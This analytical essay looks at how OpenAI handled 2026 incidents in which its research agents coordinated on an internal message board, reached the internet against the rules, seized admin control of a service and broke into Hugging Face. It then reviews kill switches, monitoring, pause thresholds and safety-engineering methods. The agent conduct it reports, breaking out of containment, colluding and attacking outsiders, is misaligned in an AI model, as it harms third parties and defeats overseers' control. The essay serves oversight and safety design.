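In May, OpenAI was training new research models as agents. Many were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some began leaving each other messages on an internal software service, and some reached the internet. Agents later did the same during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

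| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
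| 5 July | An alert after an outage, then evidence that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the internal service | Security staff took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
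| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

On 27 June, the responders saw the message board and knew which test the agents came from. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping the test. It doesn't explain why, or say whether they could have stopped it themselves. The test was meant to measure hacking, so they may have taken the hacking as a sign that it was working. If so, NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they came to regard foam strikes on the shuttle as "in-family", meaning within known experience.

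The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. They treated the alert as an ordinary security problem and made sensible repairs for that kind of problem. Staff blocked the known weakness, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Two days later they restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had internet access again, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

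The decision to restart was probably the most damaging one in the sequence. OpenAI had repaired the software, but the people in charge did not yet know why agents in a closed test had taken control of it, so they had little reason to expect different behaviour next time. OpenAI handled a restart better with another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff saw unwanted behaviour during limited use, the company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong, which gave staff a way to check whether the behaviour had changed. It then strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

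A person with full authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it is running. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which they had found in the meantime.

### How much of this is hindsight

The people on call in June had to judge one alert among others without knowing, as readers of the table do, which ones mattered. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts turned out not to matter, and OpenAI's two accounts don't give that number. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post of the same day it acknowledged that somebody had made a mistake by writing that they "should have".

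Outside experts have been harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew agents were attacking the internal service but did not monitor the service well enough to detect further attacks. Williams also had hindsight, but his complaint is about what the security team knew at the time.

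The early decisions are easier to excuse than the later ones because there was less evidence of danger at the time. In late May, a team had seen odd behaviour in an experiment, but an attack on another company would have been hard to foresee. By 27 June, agents were coordinating in a test that was supposed to keep them apart. By 7 July, responders had found an unauthorised account that would outlast any single test and settings changed without permission. Even without predicting the attack on Hugging Face, they had enough evidence to conclude that the tests should stay off until they knew who or what had done this.

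No outside investigator has confirmed OpenAI's account of these decisions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that examined the agents' behaviour, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the day the tests resumed but leaves out the warnings of May and June and the response of 5 July, which matter most for determining who could have stopped the agents.

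### OpenAI's plan for the next warning

OpenAI responded with a new protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that departs from its intended goals or limits. The protocol became part of the company's existing plan for AI safety incidents. As OpenAI's technical report describes it, the company would:

- set severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents
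- specify which security, safety and other teams must join the response
- make clear who holds the decision rights to pause or end the work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The first measure would have helped most on 27 June. The responders had found agents coordinating without permission, which is on the new list, so they would have had to escalate it even if they thought it harmless.

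OpenAI also set a time limit for responding to the most severe alerts. The monitoring system pages staff about these alerts at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Responders must now justify continuing a test, whereas in June they would have needed a reason to stop it. The Navy's depth limits for uncertified submarines also place the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

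The rule applies only after the system has rated an alert as severe, so a mistaken rating can prevent the pause. It also gives the duty to pause to several teams, so each may assume another will act. OpenAI could fix this by naming one person on each shift who must pause the work when the 30 minutes are up, while letting anyone on the shift do it sooner. The August documents say decision rights will be clear but do not name the offices that hold them. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page.

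### What OpenAI has built since August

OpenAI first used stop authority at the level of the whole company. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. On 28 September, OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. A run would then need permission to continue as well as to start. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

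By late October the company had rebuilt its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that one AI model reviews an agent's reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, a second model reads the surrounding records to reconstruct what happened. Separate investigators handle security and alignment, and the security investigators look for incidents that may require somebody to intervene. This should help with the problem of 5 July, because an investigator that reads the full record can connect an alert to earlier behaviour that the people on duty never saw.

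In November OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system for tracking and stopping research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it operates. Each research job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After an order to stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the software refuses further requests. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests.

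The check sits outside the research team's own code, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the team's cooperation or on its shutdown code being correct. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Every job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case. But the rest of the job may keep running after the model has been cut off, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent had already started might therefore keep running, so responders may still have to isolate the machine.

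Either a researcher or a monitoring system can now order a termination, CIOL reports. The monitoring system raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop suits this case because the requirement is simple and no legitimate training job should break it.

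The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing frontier training at least every 30 minutes. In its August plan, it aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gave them another 30 to dismiss a severe alert. If each step took the full 30 minutes, an agent could act for an hour and a half before anyone gave the order to stop it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed many hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but it may be too slow for a more capable model.

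OpenAI responded faster to a real incident in September than it had to the summer's, when agents first reached the internet in May and the company stopped the tests in July. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports. This is the best evidence that the changes have had an effect, but it is one case, reported by the company itself, and it happened when everyone at OpenAI was alert to this danger.

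OpenAI's replay of the July incident is less convincing. Business Today reports that the new monitoring, run on recordings of the agents' activity, raised an alarm about 30 minutes after they escaped the test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If the deployed monitors share that improvement, they were bound to do well on the recording. The alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, but on 27 June people received an alarm, investigated it and let the test continue.

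### The price of a false alarm

A developer that stops work at every alarm will stop a lot of harmless work. These stops leave computers idle and delay research, and responders will start to dismiss alarms if nearly all of them are false. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were mistaken, so outsiders cannot tell how much disruption these mistakes cause.

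A simple calculation shows when stopping is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of pausing harmless work, and *H* the harm that a pause would prevent if the danger is real. Pausing costs less on average than continuing when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor flags 9 of the dangerous jobs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones (about 100), so only about 8 per cent of the alarms are real. If a short pause costs $20,000 and a breach would cost $20 million, the developer should pause a job whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore pause all 109 flagged jobs, even though most of them are harmless.

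If each pause instead lasted for weeks and cost $2 million, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent, and the same alarms would no longer justify a pause. These figures are invented, but they show why the length of a pause matters. Stopping by default is easy to defend when the pause is short and staff can resume the job from where it left off. An 11-day halt across a company needs stronger evidence, which responders can gather during a short pause. Any responder could be allowed to pause a single job, while a senior executive would decide on a long, company-wide halt.

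Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. The developer bears the losses from pausing, but much of the harm from continuing falls on people outside the company, as it did on Hugging Face. A research team that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for stopping too high, even if its members reason carefully. Individual responders have a similar bias, because they must explain the lost time when they halt a harmless run but usually hear nothing more when they let a suspicious one continue. A company can partly correct for this by reviewing the runs that responders allowed to continue as closely as the ones they stopped, and by making clear that nobody will be penalized for a pause made in good faith.

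Stopping a system that serves outside users can do harm. A hospital that uses a model in its daily work, for example, may be worse off if the model is unavailable for an afternoon. Halting a test of hacking ability mostly wastes time and computing power, so the case for stopping by default is strongest for internal research, which is where OpenAI let its agents keep running.

### When another organisation sees the warning first

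On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that someone was breaking into its systems but did not know who. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face thought it was under criminal attack, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI had configured the test and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so it was responsible for containing the agents and for noticing if they got out. It was still running the tests three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

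Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had files containing Hugging Face's credentials. The companies compared this evidence on 20 July and quickly made the connection. A standing contact for reports about runaway agents, with the power to halt a test while staff checked, might have let them make it sooner.

Responsibility is harder to allocate when a contractor helps test a model. In 2026, the contractor Irregular took part in tests of models from Meta and Google. A contractor's involvement doesn't by itself establish who was responsible for configuring the test environment, watching for trouble, or warning outsiders if something went wrong. The contractor may be the first to see an agent leave the test environment, while the developer controls the model and knows how it normally behaves. Their contract should therefore let either side stop the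 test without asking the other, and require both to agree before it restarts. It should also name one of them to notify any third party.

OpenAI's record on notification is mixed. It told Hugging Face on the day it established the link and informed the public a day later. But it notified the Australian government late in a separate 2026 case. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is poor, because repetition made the behaviour more important to report. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software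 package store RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. A company that finds such an incident usually controls all the evidence, so it can delay disclosure unless someone else notices the damage.

In September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The complex track, which therefore has no deadline, is meant particularly for cases involving third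 parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

A developer could require whoever has the authority to stop a run to send a private warning to the organisation under attack within hours, since that person will be among the first to know that something has gone wrong. The warning can give the time of the activity, the accounts involved and the name of someone to call, and note that the cause is still uncertain. A full public account of a complex incident takes longer, and an early one may be wrong.

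## Methods for assigning responsibility across teams

After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI wrote new rules on who may stop a runaway test. A developer can look for missing decision rights before anything goes wrong, by mapping who controls what and asking how each decision could fail. Safety engineers have several methods for this, but none can give a risk owner authority that their superiors want to keep.

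### Drawing who controls whom

Nancy Leveson, whose group simulated NASA's technical authority, created an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem and describes an organisation as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process, gets feedback, and uses it to update its picture of the process before acting again (John Thomas, 2018). The controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024). One diagram can therefore include both a filter that blocks a request and a manager who blocks a release.

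A control loop can produce an accident even when every part works, because the controller may misunderstand the situation. OpenAI's leaders misunderstood theirs when they treated the alert of 5 July 2026 as an ordinary security problem.

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies STAMP to a particular system. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the controllers and what each one controls. Finally, they ask how each control action could be unsafe and what might cause that.

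For the cyber requirement, the loss is an attack by the developer's model on people outside the company. The hazard is a model above the threshold that reaches users or the network without verified safeguards. A simple version of the control structure looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold owner | Evaluators | Sets the threshold, the tests and the meaning of "verified" | Test results, incidents, and any change to the model |
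| Evaluators | Training team | Declare that a model has crossed the threshold, so that it must stay off the network | Which versions exist and what each can do |
| Training team | The model | Trains it and hands over new versions | Results from intermediate tests |
| Release lead | Operators | Approves a model for named users, tools and networks | The evaluators' findings, including what they did not test |
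| Operators | The running model | Limit its tools, pause it or disconnect it | Alerts, logs and a list of running copies |

Thomas (2020) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to provide it, or provide it when doing so is dangerous. The controller may also provide it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The next table applies these four categories to two of the actions above.

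| How the action could be unsafe | The release lead approves a model | Operators disconnect a model from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Staff keep using an older model with weaker safeguards | An agent attacks an outside company and nobody disconnects it |
| Wrong | The approval covers a tool that nobody tested with the model | The operators also disconnect the monitor, so they can't see what the agent does next |
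| Mistimed | The approval comes before the evaluators' report | The agent has already stolen passwords |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The approval stays valid after the model changes | The operators reconnect the model before anyone knows the cause |

Many of these entries are obvious once written down. The method is useful because analysts have to fill in every box, including those nobody was worried about. Few people would otherwise think to ask whether an emergency disconnection could leave responders unable to see what is happening.

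### Four gaps in the cyber requirement

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI developer. It reconstructs the developer from public documents, so its findings are about what companies publish. Four of these findings apply to the cyber requirement.

The operators can disconnect the model, but the diagram doesn't show who decides whether they should. Carlucci and colleagues found the same omission in the published material, which lists a power to pause or restrict a model but not who holds it. Companies may have settled this internally. If they have not, the person on duty in an emergency will have to find out who can make the decision.

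The release lead can temporarily give more people access to a model before an audit, but no role has the power to take access away. This matters because a research group that has used a model for a month will have built its work around it and will probably object to losing it.

An order to stop can also come too late, either because an operator who sees the danger has to wait for a manager's permission or because the warning itself is late. The company can fix the first problem by giving permission in advance, but only faster monitoring can fix the second. According to Carlucci and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring that reviewed agents' sessions after they ended. OpenAI has since built monitoring that can pause a job directly.

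The last gap occurs when the training team replaces the model. Evaluators verified the filter and the monitor against the old version, and the new one may be able to get past both. The threshold owner does not find out, because the training team has no duty to report the change. Carlucci and colleagues use this hazard to derive a requirement that the developer detect the mismatch between the new model and its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

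### What STPA costs and what it misses

Most of the evidence on the effort required comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of Google's services. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known at the design stage about the defects they found. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) reports that the company's reliability engineers have since adopted STAMP. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) claims that the approach has prevented major incidents and saved Klein's team months of rework. The main constraint seems to be a shortage of experts, since Google says it needs more of them and has had to develop its own training course.

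These are Google's own reports, and they concern outages. Unlike an outage, an AI agent might try to avoid detection. The pilot is decent evidence that the method finds design faults with little effort, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would find the faults that matter most at an AI developer. Mylius says that systematic approaches other than STPA might reach similar results.

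Two teams of analysts could also draw different diagrams of the same company and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not rank their hazards because they lack the operating data to do so. They used language models to suggest causes of failure, which Mylius also recommends as a way to save labour. But they warn that this can skew which causes people consider. A company that used its own model this way might miss the failures that the model tends to leave out.

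STPA can show that a risk owner lacks power, because the diagram has no control action leading from the owner to what they are supposed to control. In one of Mylius's scenarios, security staff detect that an agent is trying to steal data, but they lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders want to finish an important project. An analyst can add the missing control action to the diagram in an afternoon, but somebody senior then has to agree to it.

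### Sorting out kinds of responsibility

A control diagram shows who acts on what, but people can still disagree about what being responsible means. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to record responsibility in safety-critical systems that use AI. Each entry has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and must also state the kind of responsibility. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission.

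Suppose an AI agent is attacking an outside company while a night-shift responder looks for someone authorized to disconnect it. The table applies the model to this gap in authority.

| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | The missing decision to disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Role: task | A job that comes with a post | The responder must investigate alerts, but nobody has the job of ordering a disconnection |
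| Role: moral or legal duty | An obligation that comes with a post | Senior managers should make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous test |
| Causal | Helping to bring something about | The agent carried out the attack, and the engineer who gave it network access contributed |
| Legal liability | Having to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment | Probably the company, depending on the law |
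| Moral | Deserving praise or blame | Colleagues may blame the responder, although managers left the job unassigned |

Under this model, an AI system can cause harm but cannot be morally or legally responsible for it, so an explanation that names only the system is incomplete.

Ryan and colleagues then test each entry against a list of guidewords, which prompt analysts to look for particular faults. "Missing" describes the current gap. If the company tells both the responder and the research lead to deal with severe alerts, the fault is "duplicated", and each may wait for the other. If it gives the job to the research lead alone, "misassigned" may apply, because that person wants the test to finish. If it gives the job to a responder who already handles 300 alerts a night, that responder is "overloaded". A better entry would make the responder on shift responsible for disconnecting any agent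 after a severe alert, and name a deputy who takes over if the responder does not reply.

The diagrams also record who reports to whom, which would show whether the responder reports to the head of the team running the test. A responder who does may hesitate to use even a clearly assigned power.

Companies often use a simpler tool, the RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In a later paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues argue that such charts cover only high-level tasks and cannot deal with complicated supply chains or legal liability. A chart could make the head of security accountable for "incident response" without showing the responder who may disconnect an agent. The paper also replaces blame with answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person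 for their reasons. This suits an investigation better, because staff will probably be more willing to explain a decision if doing so isn't treated as admitting fault.

Ryan and colleagues tried the 2024 version on two cases. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of her path each time, so it warned the driver late. The model connects the late warning to Uber's poor risk analysis and its failure to monitor whether drivers were paying attention. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Uber settled, so no court tested its civil liability. The diagram makes this imbalance easy to see, but the researchers already knew the outcome of the case.

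The other case is more useful because nothing had gone wrong yet. The researchers were developing a tool that predicts complications in patients with diabetes. They found that nobody was assigned to check the software used to build it. They also found that many of the proposed remedies relied on the doctor to notice the tool's mistakes, so a tool meant to help doctors could give them more work and more to be blamed for.

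The main evidence for the method is these cases and comments from experts and peer reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they need more evidence. They do not state how long the work takes. It requires engineers, lawyers and people who know how the system is used. Nobody could record every decision in a large project, so a developer would have to choose a few requirements to apply it to. The later paper does not cover general frontier models, although it suggests that problems such as many hands may apply to them too.

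### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped and probably ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was supposed to find dangers of this kind.

Three organisations shared the work on that document between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the contract and accepted the result, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the team's independent adviser. In principle this is a sensible division, with one party to do the work, another to check it and a third to accept it.

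Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ had all failed in their work on the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The project team gave the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. All three tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crew's deaths.

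The report made it harder to see that nobody owned the risk of fire. Anyone who asked who was dealing with that risk could be shown a thick report with three organisations' names on it. Each organisation had a task connected with the report and could treat its own part as finished once the report moved on. An open hazard should have kept them from doing so, since somebody had to fix or accept it, but they treated finishing the report as the goal.

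Britain set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010 and introduced duty holders, named officers who are personally answerable for the risk to life from flying under their command. Duty holders sit at three levels, from the commander of an air station up to the head of the service. A duty holder who considers a risk unacceptable can stop the flying, or refer the risk upwards if they lack the means to reduce it. An AI developer could do the same for the cyber requirement by naming one person who must accept any remaining risk before release and can withdraw the model if that risk grows.

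Duty holders need time and expert staff to understand the risks they are accepting, and a person who may take the blame for an accident has a reason to be too cautious. It is also hard to tell how much duty holders have improved safety, because the new regulator was introduced at about the same time and the RAF retired this version of the Nimrod in 2010. A station commander can ground an aircraft but cannot pay for a new fuel system. If the head of the service won't pay for one, the commander must either stop the flying or accept a risk they had hoped to remove.

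### What a safety case should say about the organisation

A safety case for an AI model can have the same weakness if it describes the model in detail but contains little about the people around it. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer does not want. It reasoned that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

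In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually open about its weak points. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

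DeepMind's claim about what its model cannot do also relied on people to supervise the model. DeepMind assumed that only an exceptionally stealthy model could evade ordinary oversight. Barrett and colleagues object that the published case does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone could intervene, or how they would shut the model down.

The reviewers argue that test results alone cannot justify deploying a system that could do severe harm. They want evidence on four more matters:

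- how the developer controls changes to the model after testing it
- whether somebody has independently checked the testing software, which a model with access to the company's code might be able to alter
- who has the authority to raise an objection or veto a deployment when there is commercial pressure to continue
- whether the safety staff are competent, and can report problems without being punished for it

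For the cyber requirement, a useful entry might state that the release lead relied on this case to approve version 4 of the model for 200 researchers. It would name the risk owner and the responder's deputy. It might add that responders can disconnect the model without asking anyone, and that they did so within six minutes in each of the last three drills. These details are invented, but an outsider could check each of them, unlike a statement that "appropriate oversight is in place."

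Barrett and colleagues also recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, partly because people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a colleague. This seems to conflict with the lesson of the Nimrod, where corporate names hid the lack of an owner. A developer can address both concerns by publishing the case under the company's name and requiring a named person to accept the remaining risk.

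The review took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and produced a single round of comments. A developer that releases models every month or two could have replaced the model before such a review ended. The reviewers also applied the standard for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper, and some of the documents they found missing may exist inside DeepMind. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a safety case, but it cannot show that filling those gaps would prevent an accident. A company under pressure could describe an excellent chain of authority that its staff do not follow.

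### Sending a changed model back to its owner

A safety case covers one version of a system, but AI developers change their systems constantly. Traceability means keeping records that link each requirement to its owner, the safeguards meant to satisfy it, and the evidence that they do. Change control means nobody alters an approved system without a recorded decision. A developer needs both, because under change control it can send a model back to the right person only if the records show who that is.

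Traceability is useful even before anything changes. Barrett and colleagues recommend a plan that matches every safety requirement to the test that supports it. DeepMind's safety case included eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine of them measured much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to complete its task. A table matching each ability DeepMind was worried about to its tests would have made it easy to see which abilities had many tests and which had none.

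Suppose the training team has an improved version of the model and wants researchers to use it on the network. Under change control, this could happen as follows:

1. The existing approval lists the exact versions of the model, the filter and the monitor, along with the permitted tools, networks and users.
2. The software that starts models compares each request with this list. It refuses to start the new version because the list does not include it.
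3. The training team sends the threshold owner a description of what changed.
4. The owner decides which old results no longer count, and the evaluators repeat those tests.
5. The release lead approves the new combination, or asks for a waiver from whoever has the authority to grant one.

Because the refusal is automatic, the training team no longer has to remember to tell the owner when it replaces the model. A developer could probably add this check to a system like OpenAI's Control Room.

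The harder problem is deciding which changes count. The table gives some examples for the cyber requirement.

| Change | Evidence that it puts in doubt | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Nearly all of it | Repeat the capability tests and attack the safeguards again |
| A new tool for the same model | Results on what the model can do | Test the model and the tool together |
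| A looser filter rule | Results on how well the filter resists attack | Repeat the attacks that the old rule blocked |
| Twice as many agents with the same number of reviewers | The claim that people examine suspicious activity | Measure how long alerts wait, then add reviewers or reduce use |
| A new colour scheme for the chat window | None | Approve such changes in advance |

Small changes can do great damage. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents are evidence that poor control of changes is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that a particular procedure would have worked, since companies with strict procedures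 also have outages.

Change control takes up evaluators' time and delays every team that has to wait for them. An owner with a backlog will be tempted to approve requests without proper review, as NASA's simulated authority did. Approving harmless kinds of change in advance helps, but it also gives teams a reason to split a large change into several small ones.

It also misses changes that nobody requests. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls could weaken together over several months. Staff add exceptions to the permission rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the amount of code agents write grows faster than the number of people reviewing it. Each step is reasonable, but the same pressure to get work done causes them all, so they all reduce the margin of safety. Many developers say they have sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but their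 published documents do not name anyone who keeps the rules behind these controls up to date.

The owner of a requirement should look at totals as well as individual requests for exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the details, which an attacker could use, to an auditor in confidence. An owner might also set a limit, such as 20 open exceptions, and require the oldest to end before granting another once the limit is reached. This rule is crude, but it forces somebody to notice when exceptions are accumulating.

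Sending a changed model back to its owner achieves little if the owner can only comment on it. The safety lead in the experiments with AI agents could change anyone's work. Few owners will have that power, but the software that starts models could require the owner's signature before starting a changed one. A chief executive could still order the engineers to remove this check, but would have to do so openly, and the record would show who gave the order.
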